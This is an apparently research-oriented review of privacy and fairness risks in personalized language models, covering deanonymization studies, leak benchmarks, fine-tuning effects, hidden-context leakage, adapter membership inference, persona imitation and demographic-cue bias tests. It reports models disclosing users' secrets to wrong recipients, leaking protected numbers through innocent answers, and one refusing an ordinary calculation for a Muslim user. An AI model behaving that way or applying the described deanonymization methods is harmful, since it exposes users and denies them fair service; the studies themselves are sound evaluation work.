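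| Attribute | Score from the filtered chats | Approximate score from always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Part of the result for country probably reflects language, since a history written in Portuguese points strongly to Brazil. The model tended to classify people who wrote about technical topics as men and people who wrote fluent English as Americans. It classified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. People who fit these stereotypes therefore lose more privacy, while the rest may receive advertisements or answers meant for someone else, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

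Inference also becomes less reliable as the question becomes more specific. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports experiments in which four models inferred people's occupations from 50 tweets per person. Most did noticeably worse with narrow occupational categories than with broad ones.

Demographic attributes are only part of what a model can infer. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a tool, built for a user study, that processes up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations and draws conclusions about their identity, health, personality, values, interests, daily routines, relationships, and goals. An assessor who tests only for age and gender would miss most of these.

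### Working out who the author is

A provider that bills the user directly already knows the user's name. Identifying an author from the text matters when a service removes account details before sending a profile to the provider, when a company shares its logs with outsiders, or when someone wants to connect a named customer to an anonymous account elsewhere.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a model with web search a summary of each person's posts. The model correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

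These people had openly linked their accounts to their names, so they had probably written less guardedly than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. A smaller test avoided that problem by using interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the model appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so those numbers are uncertain.

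They also tested matching on a larger scale, searching for the owners of 987 LinkedIn pages among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical technique, which researchers once used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1%. Letting the model reason longer improved the results, so newer models would probably find more.

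In that test, everyone the attacker looked for had an account in the pool. Real attackers usually don't know whether that is true, and it affects how far they can trust a match. If a share $\pi$ of the people have an account in the pool, the share of matches that are right is

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\, t}{\pi\, t + \pi\, w + (1-\pi)\, f}$$

where $t$ is how often the attacker finds the right account when there is one, $w$ is how often they pick a wrong account when there is a right one, and $f$ is how often they pick an account when there is none to find. Suppose $t$ is 50% and both $w$ and $f$ are 2%. If everyone has an account, 96% of the matches are right. If only one person in ten does, the figure falls to 71%. An attacker can reduce false matches by answering only when more confident, but will then find fewer people. An assessor who reports linkability, meaning how well an observer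 can match a text to the person or profile behind it, should therefore say what was in the pool.

The choice of candidate profiles matters just as much in small tests. Salemi gave an attacker model a question and a non-personalized answer, and asked it to pick the matching user profile from five. When the four wrong profiles were chosen for their similarity to the right one, the model succeeded 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. When the wrong profiles were drawn at random, the model could pick the right one almost perfectly from the question alone.

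### Why deleting names is not enough

Companies often remove names, addresses and phone numbers from text before they share it. This stops a reader from looking the writer up directly, but it leaves the writer's style, subjects, and the combination of facts across their texts.

Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial tool that removes places, organizations, dates and other details. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, even though the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place. The tool worked best on facts people had stated outright and often missed local expressions and indirect clues. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes the same weakness in tools that delete a city's name but leave in a landmark found only there. A service designed to imitate a person's style also can't remove that style without losing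 what it needs.

Facts that are harmless individually can also identify someone when combined. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who posts a conference's acceptance email with the name covered and mentions that it is for a first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the site shows which city the post came from. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers may be enough to find the student's name.

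A rough calculation shows how quickly this narrows the search. If $N$ people live in an area and fact $j$ is true of a share $p_j$ of them, the expected number who fit every fact is

$$E = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m$$

provided that the facts are independent. In a city of five million, about 31 people will be women born in a particular year who have a job held by one person in a thousand, taking one in 80 for the birth year. Add a hobby shared by one person in 50, and the expected number drops below one. Real facts are often related, so the true number may be higher or lower, but each new fact that isn't implied by the others makes the group smaller.

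A long profile is riskier than a single message because it contains more details that can be matched to a person. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match them again. At a setting where 90% of its matches were right, their system found 3.1% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. Some of LaMP's film-tagging profiles contain hundreds of films.

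Long histories are also harder to clean because the same clues recur. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the system typically cited about 3% of a person's posts as evidence for an inference. The researchers deleted those posts for 30 users whose age or sex it had inferred correctly, then reran the system, which still got 73.3% of the answers right. When they deleted the same number of random posts instead, it got 88.3% right. The cited posts therefore mattered, but the remaining posts usually contained enough evidence for the same inference.

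Sending the provider less text helps more against identification than against inferences about broad groups. Zaman and Garimella found most of the signal for gender and country in the first 5% of a person's ChatGPT history, or roughly 20 messages for the median donor. A retrieval system that sends four items per request could send that much in five requests.

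## What personalized answers reveal to other people

A landlord or colleague who never sees a user's profile may still receive an email that a model wrote with the profile in its prompt. An assessor therefore has to test what the system writes as well as what the provider receives. The most obvious failure is stating a private fact to the wrong person. Readers can also infer a fact that an answer doesn't state, an adapter's weights can reveal which texts it was trained on, and an agent with a detailed enough profile can pass for the user.

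### Private facts in the wrong setting

Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who receives it. A patient tells a doctor about a new prescription but would object if it appeared in a letter to a landlord. In contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, the norms of a setting cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A tester therefore needs to label each fact for each recipient and purpose, rather than search every answer for the same list of sensitive facts.

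*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) is a benchmark built around such labels. It contains profiles of ten invented adults, with an average of 147 facts each about their health, finances, legal troubles and other parts of their lives. Each adult has about 46 tasks, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan.

That makes about 67,000 combinations of fact and task, too many to label by hand, so the researchers had GPT-5 label them. It answered as three kinds of people from a well-known series of privacy surveys: those who distrust organizations, those who weigh benefits against intrusion, and those who are mostly unconcerned. GPT-5 judged each combination ten times as each kind of person, and a fact counted as necessary or inappropriate for a task only if all the answers agreed. In the average task, about 7 facts were necessary and 84 inappropriate, while the other 56 or so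 had no label and didn't affect the score. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, which may have given it an advantage.

The tested model receives all of a person's facts in its prompt and writes a message to the recipient. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then lists the facts that the message states in full. Let $A$ be the facts that are inappropriate for at least one task, and $T_a$ the tasks for which fact $a$ is inappropriate. With $n$ messages per task, the violation rate is

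$$\text{Violation@}n = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\; \max_{t \in T_a,\; i \le n} R(y_{t,i}, a)$$

where $y_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th message for task $t$, and $R$ is 1 if the message reveals the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A second score, completeness, is the average share of necessary facts that a message includes. A model that writes nothing would have a perfect violation rate, so an assessor needs both.

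| Model | Facts revealed at least once in a wrong setting | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o had the fewest violations partly because it included less information of every kind. But that doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Claude Sonnet 4 included more of the necessary facts than Qwen3 32B and had far fewer violations.

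These figures describe what all of a user's contacts together could learn over long use, not the share of messages that leak. The test used five messages per task, and a fact counts as leaked if it appears in even one message where it is inappropriate. Suppose a fact is inappropriate for 30 tasks and has a 1% chance of appearing in each message. Over 150 messages, the chance that it appears at least once is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or about 78%. With one message per task, GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% only with five messages per task.

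Some slips were serious. One message told a landlord that the user's nursing license had been suspended, and another gave an employer's benefits office a divorce case number. More often, a model chose the right subject but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. The benchmark presents memories as one long list, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) examines whether organizing them by subject helps.

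### When other people talk to the assistant

Some assistants answer other people's questions on the user's behalf. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such assistants leak secrets, using 48 invented users and about 32,000 invented messages, blog posts, purchase records and chats. Each user has secrets, such as a planned resignation, and each secret has a list of people who may know it. Another model plays an acquaintance and tries to draw out a secret within ten rounds, while the assistant retrieves documents from the user's profile at every turn. Only a full and explicit disclosure to someone outside the list counts as a leak.

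Five models leaked secrets in 15.8% of conversations on average. When acquaintances asked directly, the rate ranged from 6.1% for GPT-5 Nano to 26.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Acquaintances who only steered the conversation toward a related topic got secrets almost as often as those who asked directly. In 36% of the relevant conversations, the assistants also withheld secrets from people who were allowed to know them.

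An instruction to protect secrets lowered the average leakage rate to 5.1%, although it raised Kimi K2's rate under direct questioning from 14.6% to 18.1%. The instruction had almost no effect on retrieval. With or without it, the retriever fetched a document containing the secret in about 62% of turns with someone who shouldn't know it. The provider would therefore still be receiving the same secrets. (A separate benchmark from *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which tests agents on 986 sequences of tasks, is also named PrivacyBench.)

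Commercial products can also disclose what they remember. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) chatted with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika as two invented people in June and July 2026. In a proof of concept, Gemini passed stored facts to an outside email recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. The test modeled an attack that uses deliberately crafted text, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary email. All five products still revealed some facts after the memories had been deleted, which matters when several people share an account.

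### Personal details the answer didn't need

Most answers go only to the user, who already knows the personal details in them. A needless detail can still reach other people if the user forwards the answer, pastes it into a document or lets someone else see the screen. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 requests, each with a set of memories that included items from unrelated parts of the user's life. A judge model rated how badly those items affected the answer. A request counted as a failure if at least one of three answers was clearly affected.

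The median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of requests, GPT-4o on 13%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18%, Gemini 3 Pro on 59.5% and a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 91%. Newer models were not always better; Gemini 3 Flash failed on 79.5%. In another 200 cases, the researchers tested whether models deferred to beliefs stored in memory when the question called for a neutral answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of them. This is mainly an accuracy problem, but an answer slanted toward the user's politics also reveals those politics to other readers.

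Ordinary users would see lower failure rates, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and requests that made several models fail, and then counted a failure if any of a model's three answers went wrong. A model whose answers each went wrong 22% of the time, independently, would score about 53% on this test. When the researchers paired each request with memories from another case, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

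Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem using PRISK, a framework that separates the effect of a written profile from that of retrieved conversations. The profile lists ten attributes, including the user's age, profession, finances, and physical and mental health. The questions don't depend on any of these attributes. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, where 100 means the answer contains no unnecessary personal references.

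Across 13 models, the average score was almost 100 without personal data and 54 with both the profile and retrieved conversations, a drop of 45.9 points. GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.5 with both, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. The profile caused nearly all of the drop, since the average was about 51 with the profile alone and 95 with retrieval alone. This comparison may understate the effect of retrieved conversations, because the system first decided whether a question needed any and may often have fetched none.

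Many of these references were easy to prevent. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the personal data raised its score from 15.6 to 91. Omissions were less visible and harder to remove. When users asked for advice, personalized models left out options that would have been useful to them, and which options they left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. A reader who knows the usual advice might infer something about the user from what is missing.

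### What invented users leave unknown

The four benchmarks count different things, so an assessor shouldn't rank their rates against each other.

| Test | Who receives the answer | What the main figure measures | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | someone the user writes to | facts revealed at least once in a wrong setting | 10 invented people |
| PrivacyBench | an acquaintance who questions the assistant | conversations in which a whole secret comes out | 48 invented people |
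| PersistBench | the user | requests with at least one bad answer in three | invented memories |
| PRISK | the user | average score from a judge model | some profiles from Reddit posts, others invented; all past chats invented |

Researchers have good reasons to invent people for these tests. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that publishing real secrets so that others could repeat the experiment would itself violate privacy. The tester also knows exactly who is allowed to hear an invented secret, which in real life is often unclear even to the people involved.

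But invented people can't show how often real users face these problems. A CIMemories profile contains three major events, such as an affair or a promotion, and well over 100 related facts. Real memories may hold much less, which matters because GPT-5's violations rose steadily as Mireshghallah and colleagues added facts that a task didn't require. Real users may also disagree with the labels. For example, a tenant who is behind on rent may want the landlord to know about an illness. Finally, ten invented people are too few to show whether a model exposes some demographic groups more than others.

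A developer could get closer to real use by asking volunteers to label their own stored facts for a few common tasks, then publishing only the rates. The labels would reflect what those users want, and nobody outside the company would need to see the facts.

### How further training can weaken discretion

A model that handles private facts well may stop doing so after a developer fine-tunes it for a particular job. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with training data that contained no privacy violations. They generated 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant asked permission before looking through emails or files, while in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking.

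They trained five OpenAI models and Llama 3 8B on each version, then gave them two tests that have nothing to do with office work. One was CIMemories, and the other was PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model must decide whether sharing something is appropriate. They measured the relative change in accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

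A fall from 80% to 40%, for example, is a relative drop of 50%. Scores for models trained on the version that didn't ask permission dropped by an average of 70.2% on PrivacyLens and about 15% on CIMemories. Scores for models trained on the version that did ask changed by less than 1.5%, so training alone didn't cause the drop. The first group had apparently learned to treat any information they could access as free to use.

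Ordinary public datasets had a smaller effect. After training on emotional-support conversations, the PrivacyLens scores of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini dropped by 24.3% and 20.4%. Customer-service chats lowered them by 17.1% and 18.9%. Even computer code that printed its internal variables caused drops of around 20%, while school mathematics problems had almost no effect. Standard tests did not detect these drops. Scores on a test of harmful behavior changed by at most 2%, and general knowledge held steady or improved. A developer therefore needs to repeat the disclosure tests after every round of training.

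Personal data in the training examples seems to make the problem worse. Inserting irrelevant demographic details into the emotional-support conversations increased GPT-4o mini's drop from 24.3% to 33.3%, although adding financial details as well reduced it to 28.5%. These experiments changed models that many people would share, so it is unclear whether a per-user adapter trained on one person's emails would have the same effect.

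### Traces in innocent-looking answers

CIMemories and PrivacyBench count a leak only if an answer states the private fact. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether a secret in the prompt also affects answers that never mention it. They gave eight proprietary models a random number to keep secret, followed by unrelated requests. None of the models revealed the number in 160 direct attempts. For each model, the researchers trained a separate program to guess the number from the text of its answers to the unrelated requests.

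The program recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, where a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries, it recovered 82% of the numbers from Claude and 44% from Gemini. With eight digits, it got 41% of the individual digits right for Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. It recovered nothing useful from GPT-5.4 Nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more. These are the best results from many combinations of requests and guessing methods, so a less thorough attacker would recover less.

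Trying to keep the number secret appears to cause the leak. Models that avoided the protected number more consistently in their answers also leaked more about it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the program did no better than chance when the confidentiality instruction was one short line, but got 64% of digits right when it was a long, detailed policy. An assessor should therefore not assume that a stricter-sounding instruction is safer.

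The attacker in these experiments knew how long the number was, and the instructions told the model exactly what to protect. Neither is usually the case when the private information is in a writing history. A second experiment, which was closer to personalization, used people from CIMemories. A trained classifier used Claude Opus 4.6's routine answers to predict whether 15 facts about health, money and similar matters were true of the user. It detected 63.8% of the true facts but also wrongly flagged about 32% of the untrue ones. A judge that considered only the content of the answers detected 8.2% of the true facts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the untrue ones. At that lower false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 14% of the true facts.

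How useful a flag is to an observer depends on how common the flagged fact is. If one user in ten has an illness, about 18% of the users flagged at the looser setting would have it, and about 39% at the stricter one. That is weak evidence about any one person, but a company screening thousands of customers might still find it useful.

Attackers who design the requests themselves can do much better. Fairoze and colleagues tested this on an agent built like a commercial product, with a US Social Security number in its context. They recovered all nine digits in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model ever gave the number when asked for it.

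The choices an agent makes for its user can also reveal information about that user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who deals with the agent through ordinary work, such as a caterer or a colleague. This observer can't see the user's profile and makes only ordinary requests. If the agent recommends vegetarian restaurants and later orders vegetarian catering, though nobody has mentioned diet, the observer can reasonably conclude that the user is vegetarian.

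Their method, UMPeek, scored more than six times as high as the best of seven earlier attacks at recovering what a system had stored about its user. The comparison covered four benchmarks and three ways of storing the profile, and UMPeek also led on three commercial memory services. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier attacks did badly. Many of them try to extract the original text of a profile, which these systems had replaced with summaries or numerical encodings. The result still shows that outsiders, and not just the provider, can learn a person's preferences from a profile stored in either form.

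Filtering the agent's responses left much of this information recoverable. Stricter controls that tracked the whole series of requests worked better but made personalization less useful.

### What an adapter's weights reveal

Per-user adapters are especially exposed to membership inference, an attempt to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on retrieval and privacy, also applies the term to retrieval systems, where the attacker tries to find out whether the text is in the stored collection. In both cases, the attacker already has the text and wants to connect it to a person, for example to learn who wrote an anonymous complaint.

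A simple test relies on the fact that training makes a model assign a higher probability to the texts it has seen. For a text $x$, the tester compares the model with and without the adapter:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{with adapter}}(x) - \log p_{\text{without}}(x)$$

If $s(x)$ is above a chosen threshold, the tester guesses that the adapter was trained on $x$. Subtracting the second term corrects for texts, such as stock phrases, that are probable under any model. The tester then reports how many training texts the method finds and how often it wrongly flags other texts.

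What the test measures depends on the comparison texts. An adapter trained on one person's reviews should make all of that person's reviews more probable, including those not used in training. If the comparison texts come from strangers, a high score may reflect only the person's style. Testing whether a particular review was in the training data requires comparison texts by the same person, preferably from the same period and on similar subjects. Both versions are worth running because an attacker may only want to identify the author.

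Small profiles make the result imprecise. If a shopper has 188 reviews, the average for LaMP's product ratings, and the adapter trains on 150 of them, only 38 remain for comparison. One false alarm among 38 is a rate of 2.6%, so a tester has to combine results from many users to measure how the attack performs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The tester should still break those results down by user, because an average can hide a few people whose texts are very easy to detect.

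An attack's success also depends on the attacker's access to the model. The company that hosts the adapter can compute $s(x)$ exactly, as can anyone who copies the adapter and has the shared model. People who see only finished answers have much less information. An assessor who reports that an attack failed should therefore say what access the attacker had.

### Imitating the user

An agent that writes like its user can also write messages the user never approved. The risk grows when the profile is easy to copy. A persona skill, for example, is a reusable file of instructions that makes an agent act like a particular person. Developers create one by having a model read someone's past conversations and describe how the person talks, thinks and makes decisions. Anyone with the file can load it into a compatible agent without the original conversations.

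Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, measured what these files contain and what agents do with them. Their benchmark has 50 simulated users with 50 short conversations each. They created the files in three ways with each of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash), and each model then used the files it had written.

The files captured 55% to 66% of the details in a user's true profile. They were most complete on communication style, at 86% to 92%, and often left out demographic facts. In one of GPT-5.4's sets, the files contained 2.4% of those facts, yet agents using them answered 29.4% of demographic questions correctly. Some of those answers were probably guesses, particularly on attributes with few possible values, but others may have been inferences from the rest of the file.

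To measure imitation, the researchers counted how many of a user's characteristic expressions appeared in an agent's writing. They compared an agent with the file, one with no information about the user and one with the user's true profile:

$$\text{VocabGain} = \frac{r_{\text{file}} - r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{none}}}$$

A score of 0% means the file made the agent no more like the user, and 100% means it worked as well as the true profile. GPT-5.4's overall scores ranged from 19% to 31%, depending on how it created the file. In situations that brought out communication style, two of its three methods scored almost 88%. Rewriting the user's messages in neutral language before creating the file cut one of those scores from 87.3% to 6.5%. However, the file still captured 70% of the user's personality traits, down from 75.7%.

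The simulated users were probably easier to imitate than real people. The researchers told the model that wrote their messages to reflect each profile in both topics and wording, so the conversations contain many clues about the user. Real people often write short, plain requests that could have come from anyone. The researchers also didn't test whether human readers could tell the agent from the person. A company that offers a writing assistant could test this by showing a consenting user's colleagues a mix of the user's real emails and generated ones.

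A model's ability to imitate a user is hard to separate from the benefit users want. On LaMP's writing tasks, for example, a larger personalization gain usually means a better imitation. A service can't remove that ability without making its writing less personal, but it can control who can use the profile and whether it sends messages without the user's approval.

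## Testing for group differences by adding demographic cues

Without demographic fields, an assessor can't compare the answers that men and women, or younger and older people, actually receive. Most researchers run an experiment instead. They take a request, add a demographic cue that signals the user belongs to one group, and record the answer. Then they replace the cue with one for another group, leave everything else unchanged, and ask again. The cue may be a name, a dialect or a plain statement such as "I am a woman".

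Social scientists used this method to test employers long before anyone used it on chatbots. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of invented applications. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. A language model is easier to test than an employer because a tester can send it the same request hundreds of times.

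If $f(x, c)$ is the average outcome for request $x$ with cue $c$, the estimated gap between groups A and B over $n$ requests is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i, c_A) - f(x_i, c_B)\big]$$

Models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so testers have to average the outcome over several runs. A careful tester also compares two cues for the same group, such as two white-sounding names, to see how much the outcome differs when the group stays the same.

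### When a different answer is a fault

When a model answers two groups differently, that may be what both groups want. Someone who asks for a story about a festival from their own culture expects the model to use information about them. Medical advice may also need to differ. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) points out that extreme tiredness with nausea is a heart attack symptom for many women but is not an emergency for most men.

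A tester can therefore call a difference a fault only when the right answer to the request is the same for every group. Suppose a user asks what starting salary to request and gives the job, the employer, the city, and their degree and experience. Race should not affect the answer, so a lower figure for a Black user is unjustified. If the user asks for a perfume recommendation instead, a difference between the answers for men and women could be good service or a stereotype, and the tester can't determine which from the test.

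Even with suitable requests, a gap between groups may not show which group is worse off. A model that tells women to see a doctor more often than men may be giving women better advice or wasting their time. Determining which requires an answer key, which is available for mathematics questions but not for most advice questions.

### Stated identities and names in older models

In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told models who the user was, using 31 identities that included "Hindu" and "senior citizen". They measured accuracy on knowledge, mathematics and programming questions, and measured safety as the share of harmful requests that a model refused.

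Finding a usable cue took some work. With some wordings, models adopted the identity themselves, and one that was meant to help a senior citizen began a calculation with "Let's see, my dear." The researchers settled on a line that calls the model a helpful assistant, followed by "I am" and the identity. They summarized the variation across a set of identities $\mathcal{U}$ in one number:

$$\text{PB}(\mathcal{U}) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\big[\lVert f(u) - \mu \rVert^2\big]}$$

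Here $f(u)$ is the pair of accuracy and safety scores for identity $u$, and $\mu$ is the average pair. If three identities scored 70 on a single measure and a fourth scored 62, the result would be about 3.5. The open models' results ranged from 1.63 to 4.76. Stating any identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on general knowledge but raised GPT-4o's. In one example, a model refused to calculate the profit on a renovated house for a Muslim user, on the grounds that flipping houses was illegal.

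This score counts all variation equally. Models usually refused harmful requests more often when the user was a minor, which is sensible but raises the score in the same way as a wrong answer in arithmetic. Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to let identity affect its reasoning or safety cut its score from 3.53 to 1.84, although such instructions often reduced accuracy for everyone.

Users rarely state their religion when asking for help with mathematics, but an assistant may well know their name. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied that case at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. They collected the opening messages of 1.1 million real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The names suggested a man or a woman, or someone who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. GPT-4o then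 judged whether the differences between paired answers fitted a harmful stereotype.

Chance alone can produce such pairs. Suppose a model suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering, and in another quarter the reverse happens. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

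For gender, this net rate was below 0.1% in randomly chosen chats for all six models they tested. It was higher when users asked for a story, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 1% for the newer models. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers. GPT-4o's judgments matched human ratings well on gender, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation was only 0.34 when it compared Hispanic and white names, so the results on race are less certain.

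ChatGPT's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name was in its memory as when it was in custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. The difference may come from the text that accompanied custom instructions, which stated that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

Both studies are now dated, since their newest models are from 2024. OpenAI still lists a first-person fairness evaluation in its system card for GPT-5.6, a much later model. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the names study, acknowledges that not everyone shares their name and that other information probably affects fairness.

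### Four ways to signal the same race

A test that uses only names relies on the assumption that a model responds to a group the same way however the prompt signals group membership. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption with 14.8 million prompts. They compared Black and white users, and men and women, in the United States.

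The researchers started with 4,440 questions about whether to seek medical care, 5,000 about what salary to ask for and 5,000 about whether some treatment was illegal. The models had to answer with yes, no or a number. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, and signaled race in four ways. In a separate run, they asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

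| Cue | What the prompt contained | GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | a memory note that the user is, for example, a Black male | 99.3% |
| Name | a memory note with a first name, such as Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | the request rewritten in African American Vernacular English | 9.7% |
| Earlier chat | a real conversation by a Black user, placed before the request | under 2% |

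To compare the cues, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much each one changed the answer to each question:

$$d_{c,g}(x) = f(x, c_g) - f(x, \text{no cue})$$

where $c_g$ is the version of cue $c$ for group $g$. They then measured whether two cues changed the same questions in the same way. A correlation of 1 means that the two patterns of change match exactly, apart from their average level and overall size, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

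The patterns for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the cue was the same, while the patterns from different types of cue correlated at only about 0.66 within the same group. An invented example with four salary questions gives the same two correlations. Each figure in the example is the change in the recommended salary compared with no cue.

| Job in the question | Black name | White name | Black user's earlier chat |
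|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +$400 | +$500 | +$200 |
| Driver | −$200 | −$200 | $0 |
| Engineer | +$100 | $0 | −$200 |
| Teacher | −$300 | −$300 | −$200 |

The two name columns have a correlation of 0.98. Adding any name changes the answers, and it hardly matters whose name it is. The first and last columns both represent Black users, but their correlation is 0.66, and they show changes in opposite directions for the engineer.

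A model can treat the groups unequally even when the correlation is 0.98. If it gave users with Black names a figure $1,000 lower on every question, the correlation would stay the same. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, separately for each cue, task and model. This ratio was usually close to 1 with names and earlier chats, but it was often further from 1 with dialect and stated race.

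The direction of the gap also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least one cue significantly favored Black users while another significantly favored white users. Reversals by gender also occurred in eight combinations. With so many prompts, though, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so a reversal may have little practical effect.

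For each combination, the researchers also found the direction most cues agreed on and counted how often a single cue pointed the other way. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may be wrong, however, because the cues that disagreed most often were dialect and earlier chats, which are closer to how people reveal their background in real use than a note stating their race is.

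This is partly because some cues barely signal race to the model, as the table of GPT-5.2's guesses shows. Cues also change other features of the prompt. An earlier chat made the prompt longer and harder to read, while the dialect version was easier to read by a standard formula. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations, and the race the model inferred predicted them in seven.

OLMo 2 never inferred a Black user from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with outcomes 4% and 8% higher on two tasks and 8% lower on the third. A test that only asks a model to guess the user's race would have missed these gaps. The dialect comparison also has a weakness, because its white reference is standard English with no cue, which people of every race write.

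### Why a second study found higher agreement

Weeber and colleagues ran a similar comparison at almost the same scale, with 10.5 million responses from seven models. These included GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, all from 2024 or 2025. The study covered ten personas: three genders, four racial or ethnic groups and three age ranges. Four of its six cues gave a name or a stated identity, either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, or in the user's message. The other two were earlier chats, written by real people or generated by a model.

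The 1,666 questions came from four sources. Models had to give advice on topics such as health, salaries and law, as well as check medical claims, judge who was at fault in personal disputes and write about political issues.

In this study, the correlations between cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, far above 0.66. The main reason is probably that Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes from the answer without a cue. In the invented example, suppose the recommended salaries without a cue run from $50,000 for the driver to $90,000 for the engineer. Changes of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect the order, so the correlation between any two columns of full salaries would be almost 1. Weeber and colleagues also left out dialect, the cue that agreed least with the others.

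Different demographic cues can produce highly correlated answers and still lead to different conclusions about groups. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and characteristic for significant differences between personas. They found differences in one combination when the system prompt included a name, in 20 when the user's message stated an identity, and in nine when the cue was real earlier chats. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

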